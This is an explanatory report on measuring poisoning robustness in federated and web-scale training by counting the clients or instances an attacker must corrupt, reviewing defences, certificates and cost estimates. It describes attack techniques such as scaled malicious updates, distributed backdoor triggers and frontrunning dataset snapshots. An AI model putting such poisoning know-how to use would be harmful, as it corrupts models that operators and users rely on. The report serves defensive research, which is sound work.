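# Attack cost as a robustness metric: how many poisoned clients or training instances it takes to make a model misbehave

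## What is being attacked, and what does an attack cost measure?

The attack cost of a machine-learning system is the smallest number of training participants or training examples that an attacker must corrupt to make the trained model misbehave in a specified way. For example, if an attacker can get a certain type of scam past a spam filter by tampering with 40 of its training emails, and no attacker can do it with fewer, the filter's attack cost for that type of scam is 40.

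Security researchers call this kind of tampering poisoning. It happens while the model is still learning, unlike attacks on a finished model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Real attacks have since targeted systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them. In 2016, Microsoft took its Tay chatbot offline after Twitter users poisoned it in less than a day of conversation. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to confuse Gmail's spam filter.

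Researchers apply attack cost above all to federated learning, where outsiders do more than supply data: they carry out part of the training themselves.

### One round of federated averaging

In federated learning, many parties train one model together and keep their data to themselves. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it at Google with phones in mind, since typed messages and private photos are useful for training and awkward to collect. Each participant is a client (some papers say "user"), and a central server coordinates them. Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, repeats the same round many times over:

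1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current model.
2. Each chosen client trains that model on its own data for a few passes, and ends up with slightly different parameters.
3. The client sends its result back. The difference from the model it received is its update. The data stay where they are.
4. The server averages the results, with more weight for clients that hold more data. The average is the model for the next round.

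Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for credit-risk prediction, according to a survey of 50 papers on defences by Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025). The survey, *Decoding FL Defenses*, separates two settings. "Cross-device" systems have from a few thousand to billions of clients, mostly phones and other small devices, and only a tiny fraction take part in any round. "Cross-silo" systems have up to about 100 clients, typically banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round. Ten hostile clients are a serious problem in a cross-silo system, where they make up about a tenth of the clients or more, but a negligible share of a cross-device one.

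The weak point is the average in step 4. The server has no access to the data behind an update, and a plain average puts no limit on how far one participant can shift it. Suppose ten clients have equal weight and nine of them send an update of +1 for some parameter. If the tenth sends −109, the average is −10, so the parameter falls even though nine of the ten updates would raise it.

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the plain average. Some take the median of each parameter or trim extreme values before averaging. Another, Krum, keeps the update closest to its neighbours. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) describes such rules as replacing the average with a statistic that a minority of corrupted inputs cannot move far. Practitioners have mostly not adopted these rules. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026)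 lists 14 federated learning platforms from industry and academia. All 14 offer FedAvg, and 11 have no entry under security guarantees.

### How attackers poison a model, and what for

A data poisoner corrupts training examples, or instances, and lets training run as usual. This works against any machine-learning system, including one where a single company holds all the data. A model poisoner needs control of a federated client, which lets the attacker skip honest training and send the server arbitrary numbers.

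Model poisoning is stronger than data poisoning because the submitted updates "need not correspond to ordinary local training" (*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, 2026). A model poisoner could send any update that a client would produce from corrupted data. So if the attacker holds the same clients in both cases, the attack cost under model poisoning cannot be higher than under data poisoning.

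How much lower the attack cost is depends partly on dilution. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites experiments in which mislabelled data did little harm in federated training, because averaging with honest updates diluted the poisoned signal. A model poisoner can easily counter this by multiplying its update by ten if ten clients share the average. Chen and colleagues found that this crude scaling can noticeably reduce the model's ordinary accuracy, so the attacker risks detection. More careful attacks stay within the range that a defence accepts. Khan and colleagues use one that starts from the mean of the honest updates and moves in a harmful direction, chosen to suit the data, as far as the server's filter allows.

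To do that at full strength, the attacker has to know what the honest clients sent. Chen and colleagues call this impractical, and in their tests malicious clients see only each other's past updates. This is a disagreement about the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, controls and can change. The same system has a lower attack cost under a threat model that gives the attacker more knowledge or control.

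The other thing to settle is what the attacker wants. Three aims come up again and again:

- **Lower overall accuracy.** The attacker wants the model to be bad at everything. Papers call this an untargeted, Byzantine or availability attack.
- **Flip chosen labels.** The attacker wants one type of input misread and the rest left alone. It might relabel every stop sign in its own data as a speed-limit sign, so that the finished model makes the same mistake.
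- **Plant a backdoor.** The attacker adds a small trigger, such as a patch of pixels in a corner, to some training images and gives them a label of its choice. The model works normally until someone shows it an image with the trigger, and then it gives the attacker's label.

Backdoors are the hardest of these to notice because ordinary test data contain no trigger. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which each malicious client embeds a different piece of the trigger, which makes the whole trigger harder to detect.

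The number of clients an attack needs depends on its aim. NIST notes that attacks on overall accuracy usually require the adversary to control a large percentage of the clients. Khan and colleagues call targeted attacks "much weaker" than untargeted ones, meaning that they spoil only a subset of inputs. An attack that does less damage can still need fewer clients, and a backdoor is meant to do limited damage.

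NIST reports that most backdoors fade from a model if the compromised clients stop taking part regularly, and the attacker does not control how often they are selected. Chen and colleagues calculate that when the server draws a tenth of the clients each round, a given client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five consecutive rounds. A backdoor that needs steady reinforcement will therefore need more compromised clients.

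### Counting attackers instead of scoring attacks

Few papers report an attack cost. Researchers usually fix the share of malicious clients, run some attacks, and report how well the attacks worked. They measure a backdoor by its success rate, which is the percentage of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label, and an untargeted attack by the drop in accuracy. Khan and colleagues set the share at 20% in their experiments and describe it as a common benchmark.

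This is a poor way to compare defences. Here is an invented example with 100 clients, two defences and one backdoor attack. The attack succeeds once the model gives the attacker's label to at least half of the triggered inputs.

| Malicious clients (of 100) | Success rate against defence A | Success rate against defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 4% | 4% |
| 12 | 55% | 4% |
| 20 | 93% | 9% |
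| 35 | 99% | 58% |

A paper that tested only at 10% would report a tie, even though defence A fails when the attacker adds two more clients and defence B fails only at about 35. Testing at 20% would separate A from B but miss the difference between two other defences that fail at 25 and 45. Reporting the number at which each defence fails avoids this problem, which arises with any single share, and also shows the operator of a real system how many participants an intruder would have to take over.

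People have argued for years about what share of compromised clients is realistic. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) criticised the literature for assuming percentages that do not occur in real deployments. Chen and colleagues criticise attacks that need 20% to 50% for the same reason, and test with 1% to 10%. An attack cost lets readers compare the number with what they think a plausible attacker could control, though it does not settle which share is realistic.

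The share of malicious clients can also be measured against either the clients in one round or the whole population. Some experiments put a fixed number of attackers into every round. A real server draws clients at random, so the attacker has to control enough of the population to get that many drawn. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a server draws 10 of 100 clients per round, the attacker needs 71 of the 100 to have at least 4 malicious clients in a given round with 99% probability. (The exact answer is 69 if the server draws ten different clients each time.) An attack that uses 40% of the clients in each round can therefore require control of about 70% of the population.

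Success rates have other problems that also affect attack costs. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) objects to averaging them over randomly chosen targets, because the average mixes inputs that are easy to flip with ones that are very hard to flip. Chen and colleagues average the rate over the final tenth of the training rounds instead of measuring it only after the last one, because it can vary a good deal from round to round. Anyone reporting an attack cost still has to decide which targets count, when to measure the success rate and how high it must be.

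In this report, "attack cost" means the number of poisoned clients or training instances, as defined at the start, but *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) uses the term for money. In its figures, an attacker pays $179 to inject 179 fake clients and $17,000 to compromise 170 real ones.

### What an attack shows and what a proof shows

The 12 and the 35 in the example apply to one particular attack. A cleverer attacker might beat defence B with 20 clients, or with 8. Finding the true attack cost by experiment would require trying every possible attack, and under model poisoning a client can send any list of numbers. The true number usually can't be found this way, so researchers look for upper and lower bounds on it.

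Suppose a team uses 30 malicious clients to plant a backdoor in a system. The attack cost is then at most 30. If someone also proves that no attack with 3 clients can succeed, the cost is at least 4, so it is somewhere from 4 to 30.

Both steps work because an attacker can let spare clients behave honestly. Any attack that is possible with 30 clients is therefore possible with 31, and a proof that no attack with 3 clients can succeed also covers 1 and 2.

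A failed attack is much less informative. If the same team tries again with 20 clients and fails, the attack cost may still be 20, or even 10, because the team may have picked a bad attack, as often happens. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* that new attacks, adapted to specific defences, have broken defences that had looked robust in experiments. A failed proof is just as uninformative in the other direction, because the mathematician's method may prove nothing beyond 4 clients even though no real attack works with fewer than 25.

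Papers also use definitions of robustness that differ by one. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) defines it as the smallest number of changed labels that lets the attack succeed, and notes that others prefer the largest number at which the attack still fails. The same result could therefore be reported as 4 in one paper and 3 in another.

Researchers call this kind of proof a certificate. It covers every attack the threat model allows, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It gives no guarantee against attacks outside that model, such as taking over the server, which Xie and colleagues assume is trustworthy.

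Some certificates start from differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data. A training procedure is differentially private if changing one client's data, or one instance, barely changes the odds of producing any particular model. In federated learning, the server can achieve this by capping the size of each update and adding random noise, though this usually lowers accuracy. Limiting each client's influence on the model also limits how much that client can poison it, and Xie and colleagues use this to prove a minimum number of attackers for a given amount of damage.

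## How is attack cost defined formally?

Let D be the clean training data, M the training procedure and k the number of items the attacker may corrupt. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, collect every dataset that differs from D in at most k items into one set, B(D, k). They picture it as a ball with D at the centre and radius k. The true attack cost, k*, is the smallest radius at which the ball contains a dataset that does what the attacker wants:

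k* = min { k : some D′ in B(D, k) makes M(D′) reach the target }

For model poisoning, the ball must contain model updates as well as data. Xie and colleagues let each of the k attackers change both its own data and its model before submitting the model.

The attack cost is 0 if the clean model already misbehaves in the stated way, and infinite if no number of corrupted items is enough. The infinite case occurs under the strictest form of differential privacy (δ = 0), where Ma and colleagues prove that an attacker can get closer to its goal by changing more items but can never reach it exactly, unless the clean model already meets that goal.

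### The breakdown point

Statisticians have counted corrupted data points in this way since the 1960s. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the "breakdown point" to Hampel's 1968 dissertation, and the simpler finite-sample version to Donoho (1982) and Donoho and Huber (1983). That version is the smallest share of the data that someone must alter to push an estimate arbitrarily far from its original value.

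The numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a mean and median of 4. Changing the 6 to 1,000,006 raises the mean to 200,004, and a larger number would raise it further. One bad value can therefore move the mean arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 1/5, or 1/n for n values. The median stays at 4 even if the 5 also becomes enormous. An attacker must corrupt three of the five values to guarantee that the median is a bad value, so its breakdown point is 3/5. For n values, the median's breakdown point is ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down, so for large n the attacker must corrupt about half the data.

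No estimator that shifts along with the data can tolerate more corrupted values than the median. Davies and Gather give the example of 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5+λ, 1.8+λ and 1.3+λ, where the last three values are the first three shifted by λ. Nothing in the data shows which three are genuine, so any such estimator breaks as λ grows.

A breakdown point multiplied by the sample size n is an attack cost, with unlimited movement of the estimate as the target. That target does not suit a classifier, whose accuracy can't fall below zero. Davies and Gather illustrate the problem using a regression estimate capped at n and −n. Its breakdown point is 1, the highest possible, because the estimate cannot leave that range. They still prefer infinity to "some large number" for problems like the mean and median, because it keeps the definition simple.

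A finite target can also expose weaknesses missed by the breakdown point, which Loh (2023) calls "a very rough notion" in *Robust statistics*. Suppose an attacker wants to move the median of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Replacing the 2 with a very large number moves the median by 1, from 4 to 5. Moving it by 2 takes two changes, and moving it any further takes three. The attack cost is therefore 1, 2 or 3 depending on the target, while the breakdown point reflects only the 3. The same applies when a federated server takes the median of each parameter. Moving a parameter arbitrarily far takes about half the clients in a round, but a smaller group can still shift it within the range of the honest updates, round after round.

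### What to fix before counting

An attack cost has no definite meaning until its author has stated six things:

- the learner, meaning the training algorithm and all its settings;
- the threat model;
- the unit, which is clients or instances;
- the measure of misbehaviour, such as a backdoor's success rate;
- the threshold on that measure;
- the treatment of chance, since two training runs on the same data usually produce different models.

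The kind of change allowed matters as well as the number of changes. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, distinguish two attackers. The first can alter a limited number of training instances but must keep each close to the original. This is called a clean-label attack if only the features can change, and label flipping if only the labels can. The second attacker can replace the same number of instances with any valid input. This includes every change the first attacker can make, so the second attacker's cost cannot be higher.

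Corrupting a median takes twice as many poisoned values when the attacker can only add data as when they can replace it, even though *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) gives the median a breakdown point of about one half in both cases. With 100 honest values, an attacker needs to replace 50 or add 100, because adding values leaves all the honest ones in place. Similarly, if a federated server used a median over 100 honest clients, an attacker would need to hijack 50 of them or add 100 fake ones.

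The formula assumes an attacker with perfect knowledge, because a harmful dataset in the ball counts whether or not the attacker could find it. For an attacker who sees less, such as the malicious clients in Chen and colleagues' tests, the minimum has to be taken over strategies, which are rules for what to send given what the attacker has seen so far.

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* assumes the attacker knows that the victim will train a linear classifier, but not how. It defines attack cost as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every label in the poisoned training set and gives the test point the attacker's label. This number can be too low for a real system, because the victim's training may produce a different classifier that fits equally well. It can also be too high. If every linear classifier makes at least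 100 mistakes on the clean data, the number is at least 100, even if the clean model already gives the test point the attacker's label.

Researchers also handle randomness in different ways. Sosnin and colleagues fix the random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Their attacker knows the seed, and their guarantees hold only for that seed. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows what kind of noise the learner will add but not the values it will draw, so they average the attacker's result over all possible draws.

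An average success rate can hide large differences between training runs. Suppose ten malicious clients plant a backdoor that works on every triggered input in half of all training runs, and on none in the other half. Ten clients are enough if the target is an average success rate of 50%, but not if the target is a success rate of 50% in nine runs out of ten. Xie and colleagues also use averages. Their guarantee for a single prediction covers the label with the highest confidence averaged over training runs, but any one trained model may give a different label. An operator who trains once and deploys the result would probably rather know the share of runs in which an attack works.

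### How the target changes the number

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* reports that changing two labels among thousands of training examples can make a classifier read one handwritten "0" as a "4". Predictions on other images may be much harder to change. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* sorts inputs into vulnerable and robust ones by how the model behaves during a clean training run, without running any attack, and finds that real attacks do substantially worse on the robust ones.

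A target for overall accuracy depends on many such predictions. Suppose a model gets all five test inputs right, and flipping each one alone would take 2, 5, 9, 20 and 40 corrupted instances. An attacker who wants any single error needs 2. To bring accuracy down to 40%, the attacker must flip three inputs with the same poisoned dataset, which takes at least 9. It may take many more, because a change that flips one input can make another harder to flip. Getting all five wrong takes at least 40.

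For a backdoor, the threshold is a success rate. In the earlier example with 100 clients, the attack on defence A reached 55% with 12 malicious clients and 93% with 20. The smallest number that worked is therefore 12 if the threshold is 50%, and 20 if it is 90%. Against defence B, the attack passed 50% with 35 malicious clients and never reached 90%, so the experiment gives no upper bound on the attack cost at the 90% threshold.

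Ma et al. and Xie et al. also use a relative target. They define the attack inefficacy, J, as how far the poisoned model is from the attacker's goal, averaged over training randomness. For a backdoor, J is the model's loss on triggered inputs, with the attacker's label treated as correct. The attack succeeds once J falls to 1/τ of its value for the clean model, so with τ = 2 the attacker must halve J.

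Halving a loss does not always change the prediction. With the common cross-entropy loss, a loss of 4 on an input means the model gives the attacker's label a probability of e⁻⁴, or about 2%. In a two-class task, halving that loss to 2 raises the probability to about 14%, so the model still predicts the other label. Halving a clean loss of 1 raises the probability from 37% to 61%, which flips the prediction. The same τ can therefore mean a working backdoor in one system and a harmless shift in another, and a bound on k for τ = 2 is of little use for estimating success rates without the clean loss.

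When the attacker wants to raise the loss, as in an attack on accuracy, Ma and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the loss. J is then negative, and the target is τ times the clean value. If the clean loss is 0.2 and τ is 10, the attacker has to raise the loss to 2.

Some attackers aim for one particular model instead of a type of behaviour. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) gives a lower bound on the number of poisoned instances this takes. With fewer instances, some other classifier always has a lower loss on the combined clean and poisoned data, so training would not produce the attacker's model. The bound does not apply to causing the misbehaviour in general, because a different model might misbehave in the same way and need far fewer instances.

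Making a target stricter can never lower k*. Every poisoned dataset that gives a backdoor a 90% success rate also gets it past 50%, so a number of poisoned instances that is enough for 90% is also enough for 50%. This holds only when meeting one target means meeting the other, so it doesn't rank a 90% backdoor success rate against, say, a 5% loss of accuracy.

B(D, k+1) contains everything in B(D, k), so the best possible attack never gets worse as k grows, although a particular attack can. *XFED* (2026) found that FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates look alike, performs poorly against a few attackers and better against many. If an attack succeeds with 10 clients and fails with 15, k* is still at most 10.

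Researchers more often fix k and look for the greatest harm. If they could find the true maximum at each k, they could find k* by raising k one step at a time until the harm reached the threshold. Sosnin and colleagues find this maximum for small linear models by writing the poisoning, the training and the final test as a single optimisation problem. In general the search is hard. Even for linear classifiers and label changes alone, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that deciding whether the minimum number of label changes needed falls below a given number is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

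### From tolerated attackers to attack cost

If a system provably withstands m attackers, its attack cost is at least m + 1, and exactly m + 1 if m is the largest number it withstands.

Statisticians also use two definitions of the breakdown point, which differ by one altered value. Loh uses the largest fraction of values that can be altered while the estimate stays bounded, and Davies and Gather use the smallest fraction that can make it unbounded. For five values, Loh's definition gives 0 for the mean and 2/5 for the median, while Davies and Gather's gives 1/5 and 3/5.

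Certificates can be misread in the same way. Xie and colleagues prove that a prediction stays the same for any number of attackers strictly below a bound K. They call K "the certified number of adversarial users", but the guarantee doesn't cover K attackers. K comes from a formula and is usually not a whole number. If K is 3.4, the guarantee covers up to 3 attackers, so the attack cost is at least 4. If K is exactly 3, it covers only 2, so the attack cost is at least 3. In both cases, the lower bound on attack cost is K rounded up to a whole number.

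Their other bound on k is the minimum number of attackers needed to cut J by a given factor. It is already a lower bound on the attack cost without adding 1. It only needs rounding up to a whole number, so a bound of 4.6 means at least 5 attackers.

### Other things that papers call "attack cost"

Ma and colleagues call J the "attack cost". They prove a lower bound on J for an attacker who changes at most k items, and bound the number of items separately in a corollary. J is a loss, which might be 0.3, so their "attack cost" is not comparable with a number of training examples.

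In *Certified Robustness for Free in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2021) carried the term over to federated learning as "certified attack cost". In the longer 2023 paper, Xie and colleagues kept the definition but renamed it "certified attack inefficacy". The newer name is better because J measures how unsuccessful the attack is, not the resources the attacker uses.

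In research on bandits, attack cost is what the attacker expends, measured by the size of the changes rather than their number. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, such as a product to recommend, and learns from the loss it sees after each choice. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, study an attacker who alters that loss before the algorithm sees it. The cost in each round is the size of the alteration, and the "cumulative attack cost" is the sum over all rounds. A hundred alterations of 0.01 therefore have the same cumulative cost as one alteration of 1. The attacker can make the algorithm pick a chosen option in all but a vanishing share of rounds, while the cumulative cost grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

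*Fake or Compromised?* measures attack cost in dollars. In this report, the term always means the count, k*, and J is the attack inefficacy.

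## Should one count clients, instances or something else?

The count k* can be the number of corrupted clients or training instances. An attacker who corrupts an instance controls one training example in a client that otherwise follows the protocol, while an attacker who corrupts a client controls all its data and perhaps its update too.

If the attacker can only alter existing data, the attack cost in clients and the attack cost in instances limit each other. A successful attack on 30 instances touches at most 30 clients, so the attack cost in clients cannot exceed the attack cost in instances. If no client holds more than 100 instances, an attack that succeeds with 3 clients changes at most 300 instances. An attack cost of 30 instances could therefore correspond to between 1 and 30 clients, depending on whether the poison still works when the attacker concentrates it in a few clients.

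In model poisoning, a client can send gradients that no training data could produce. *Back to the Drawing Board* gives the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is 0 or 1 whatever the data, but a model poisoner can report 500. An attack with three such clients may therefore succeed even if one with 300 corrupted instances fails.

### Why instance-level guarantees need obedient clients

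Xie and colleagues derive certificates for both clients and instances from differential privacy. For clients, the server caps the size of each update and adds the noise. An attacker who multiplies its update by 50 gains little, because the server cuts the update back to the cap.

When the unit is the instance, each client itself caps the effect of every example on each training step and adds noise before sending its update. A hostile client could skip both steps, and nothing would then limit the effect of its examples. Xie and colleagues therefore assume that attackers follow the private training protocol, including the random choice of examples for each step, but may alter their data in any way.

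They defend the assumption by arguing that participants often run a ready-made training program. That is reasonable for someone who types misleading text into an ordinary phone keyboard, but not for the malware described in *XFED*, which detects when an infected phone joins a training round and changes the update before the phone sends it. An instance-level certificate of this kind covers only data poisoning.

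### Five clients or twelve images

Xie and colleagues compare clients and instances on the 0s and 1s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With ε near 0.4, they certify predictions against about 5 hostile clients under client-level privacy, which they equate to roughly 1,250 poisoned instances. Under instance-level privacy, they certify predictions against about 12 poisoned instances. They acknowledge that the set-ups differ and call the comparison approximate.

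| | Client-level privacy | Instance-level privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 200 | 10 |
| Clients in each round | 20 | 10 |
| Average images per client | 63 | 1,267 |
| Who adds the noise | the server | each client |
| δ | 0.0029 | 0.00001 |
| Accuracy without an attack | about 89% | about 99.6% |
| Certified against | about 5 clients | about 12 images |

The figure of 1,250 looks too high. It would require 250 images per client, or 50,000 images for 200 clients, but MNIST has only 12,665 training images of 0s and 1s. An even split gives each client about 63, so five clients hold about 317. The figure of five clients is also doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper Xie and colleagues report that they can certify against at most about 4 clients on MNIST, with ε near 0.63.

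Even 317 images is 26 times as many as 12, but the comparison only holds if the attacker puts all the poison in five clients. An attacker who changes one image in each of 12 clients exceeds the limit of the client-level certificate, while an instance-level certificate for 12 images would cover the attack.

The instance-level certificate has the opposite weakness. Twelve images are about 1% of what one client holds in the ten-client system. If the ten clients were hospitals and one poisoned all its data, the certificate would not apply, even if that hospital ran the training software honestly.

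The difference between 5 and 12 doesn't come mainly from the units either. Xie and colleagues use the same formula for clients and instances (a later section derives it), with no term for the type of unit. The formula depends on δ, which is 290 times larger in the client-level experiment. At ε = 0.4, a prediction made with complete confidence could be certified against at most 6 corrupted units with the larger δ, and 13 with the smaller one. Both reported maxima also apply only to the best-protected test images, and the method certifies no images against larger numbers of attackers.

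The main drawback of the client-level guarantee is lower accuracy. Without privacy, both systems classify more than 99.6% of test images correctly. Hiding everything one client contributed takes more noise than hiding one image, and accuracy falls to about 89% in the 200-client system. The certified numbers alone are not enough to choose between the guarantees, because the choice also depends on whether protection against whole clients is worth this loss of accuracy.

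### Counts and shares

For defences that replace the plain average, the share of hostile clients largely determines the possible damage. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, study a server that prepares for f̂ hostile clients out of n when there are really f. As long as f̂ is at least f, the best possible guarantee on the squared error of the server's average is proportional to

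f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

If the server prepares for exactly as many hostile clients as there are, this ratio is 10/80, or 0.125, with 10 hostile clients among 100. It is the same with 100 among 1,000, but drops to about 0.01 with 10 among 1,000.

The server also has to choose f̂ without knowing f. If it uses a trimmed mean that discards the 10 highest and 10 lowest values of each parameter, and 11 clients send enormous values, one of those values remains and can shift the average by any amount. The attack cost for unlimited damage is 11, however many clients there are. Preparing for more attackers raises that number but makes the average less accurate when nobody attacks. With 100 honest clients, the formula gives 0.11 for a server that prepares for 10 attackers and 0.67 for one that prepares for 40.

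Chen, Zhang and Huang assume that every client takes part in every round, but phones take part in only some. Suppose an attacker controls 10 clients out of 10,000, and the server draws 100 at random for each round. Each round then includes an average of 100 × 10/10,000, or 0.1, malicious clients. At least one takes part in about 10% of rounds, and two or more in roughly one round in 240. In the other 90% or so, the attacker has no influence. When one malicious client is drawn, it makes up 1% of the participants, ten times the attacker's share of the population.

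How often malicious clients take part in training depends heavily on the total number of clients. Ten malicious clients among 100,000 would take part in only about 1% of rounds. One among 1,000 would take part in 10%, the same as ten among 10,000.

Rare participation also limits what an attacker knows. According to *Back to the Drawing Board*, a model poisoner sees the current model only when the server selects at least one of its clients. In the example with 10,000 clients, the attacker would need to control about 69 of them to see the model in half of all rounds.

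Shares of clients are misleading when people use them to judge whether an attack is realistic. *Back to the Drawing Board* puts the practical limits at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, compared with 20% to 50% in earlier work on untargeted attacks. It applies these limits to cross-device systems with a thousand to ten billion clients. A share of 0.01% is 100,000 phones in a system of a billion, 100 in a system of a million, and less than one in a system of a thousand. An attacker who can hijack 100 phones can do so whatever the size of the system, so a fixed percentage probably overestimates what an attacker can do in the largest systems and underestimates it in the smallest.

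### What a corrupted client costs

An operator cannot judge from a count alone how hard an attack would be to carry out. The figures in *Fake or Compromised?* work out to $1 for each fake client and $100 for each real one that the attacker compromises. An attack that needs 500 clients would then cost $500 with fake clients or $50,000 with compromised ones.

*Back to the Drawing Board* estimates that an attacker pays about $25 to buy and unlock each phone. At that price, controlling 0.01% of a billion-phone system costs $2.5 million, and controlling 0.01% of a million-phone system costs $2,500. Other expenses hardly depend on the number of phones. The attacker has to avoid antimalware services and Android's own abuse checks, and may need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. The paper argues that people with that much access could make money more directly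 from stolen logins, advertising fraud or ransomware. It also argues that an app insider who could reach 10% of clients or more could probably control the server too, in which case the usual threat model no longer applies.

Whether attack cost should be based on fake clients depends on how well the operator checks accounts. *Back to the Drawing Board* assumes that production systems keep fake clients out, and argues that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its checks before it deploys federated learning. *XFED* agrees that emulators make fake clients cheap but verification makes them risky, and instead proposes spreading malware through malicious apps or compromised software updates. Each infected phone computes its own poisoned update from its own data and the models it receives, so the attacker doesn't need a network to coordinate the phones.

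This is a good reply to the argument that coordination is too expensive. It is less convincing about the cost of gaining access, because 20% of a million clients is still 200,000 infected phones. But once an attacker has a working exploit and a way to spread it, the 200,000th phone may cost almost nothing, in which case multiplying the number of clients by a price per client would greatly overstate the total cost.

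The cost of an attack also depends on the access it requires. In experiments with plain averaging on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, *Back to the Drawing Board* reports that data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%. Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered it to 73.4%, which is five times the damage with a tenth as many clients. Even if breaking into a client's software cost ten times as much as corrupting its data, model poisoning would have done five times the damage for the same money.

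Clients can also differ in how much data they contribute. *Back to the Drawing Board* allows a data poisoner to hold up to 100 times as much data as the average client. In a round with 99 average clients, federated averaging would give a poisoner with that maximum just over half of the total weight, though it would still count as one client. The paper finds that limiting how much data each client can contribute is a highly effective defence against data poisoning. Such a limit also makes a count of clients more meaningful.

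### Poison that accumulates over time

Counting instances works badly when anyone can add as many as they like. Large datasets contain billions of examples from the public internet, too many to check by hand. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) presents two attacks that guarantee that malicious examples enter such datasets, and examines their feasibility on ten popular ones. The paper reported no known real attacks of this kind at the time.

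One of the two attacks, frontrunning, depends on timing. The attacker plants content just before someone takes a snapshot of a site, so that the snapshot preserves it even if moderators soon remove it. The proposed defences are to take snapshots in a random order, or to delay new content until trusted moderators have had time to undo bad edits. These defences make the attack harder to time but don't limit the number of poisoned examples.

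Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, propose measuring attacks by time instead. Someone who can post 100 poisoned pages today can often post 10,000, but cannot post them last year. They define two measures:

- **Earliness** is the time from the first poisoned instance to the end of data collection.
- **Duration** is the time from the first poisoned instance to the last.

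The attacker may add or remove any number of instances but cannot backdate them.

Their defence trains a separate model on each month's data and takes a majority vote among the latest models. Suppose 24 monthly models all give a headline the same label. An attacker who started in the last 11 months can have corrupted at most 11 of them, however much poison they posted, so the other 13 still form a majority. Changing the result takes at least 12 corrupted models, which could produce a tie.

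Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, where the task was to name each headline's section. With 24 voting models, they could guarantee predictions for a sizeable share of headlines against attacks that began as long as 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. The duration figures are lower because limiting only an attack's duration allows more attacks. An attack that began 8 months ago has lasted at most 8 months, but an 8-month attack could also have taken place a year ago. The task was hard even without an attacker, since a model trained on the latest month alone got only 54% of headlines right, with 41 sections to choose from.

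The same vote also gives a lower bound in instances. Each of the 12 models learned from a different month, so the attacker must poison at least one headline in each of 12 months. This guarantee seems very weak when stated as 12 headlines out of about 65,000, but fairly strong when stated as an attack that must continue for a year. If adding a headline is easy and starting early is difficult, the number of months is more useful to the operator.

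An attacker with a long-lived website, though, can easily plant poison and wait. The measure also works only if data arrive gradually and have reliable dates. If a company scrapes its whole dataset in one day and records only that date, every instance has the same date and the monthly vote is impossible.

In federated learning, an attacker can partly make up for having fewer clients by attacking over more rounds. The 10 malicious clients in the sampling example would take part about 100 times in total over 1,000 rounds, and 100 malicious clients would do the same in 100 rounds. The two attacks may not be equally strong, because honest clients may undo earlier damage between the attacker's turns. Still, a count of malicious clients means little without the number of training rounds.

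### Why the count is still useful

An operator who knows the count can usually estimate the other quantities. Suppose a certificate covers 5 hostile clients, so that an attack needs at least 6. At the prices above, that is $6 for fake accounts, $150 for phones or $600 for compromised clients. If the operator's checks keep fake accounts out, the $6 figure no longer applies, but the proof stays the same. A paper that reported only "$600" would be out of date as soon as prices changed, and readers could not work out the number of clients without knowing the original price per client.

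A lower bound on the number of clients gives a lower bound on the attack's monetary cost only if each client is priced at the lowest rate available to the attacker. An upper bound should use the price of the clients in the successful attack, plus fixed costs such as engineers.

Counts also suit proofs, because a proof can cover all datasets that differ in at most k items without any assumption about what the items cost, whereas a bound in dollars requires one about prices. Wang and Feizi show that proofs can also measure an attack in months if the data have trustworthy dates, and that an operator can limit time and number together.

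Papers that report only "ten clients" are hard to compare. If a paper reports "ten model-poisoning clients out of 10,000, with 100 drawn in each of 1,000 rounds", readers can work out the attacker's share of clients, how often the attacker takes part and, with a unit price, a rough cost. If a paper counts instances, readers also need to know how many clients the poison may be spread across and whether those clients follow the training protocol.

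Malware has no fixed price per client, which makes the attack cost hard to convert to money. The operator can instead estimate how many clients a single outbreak could reach and compare that number directly with the attack cost.

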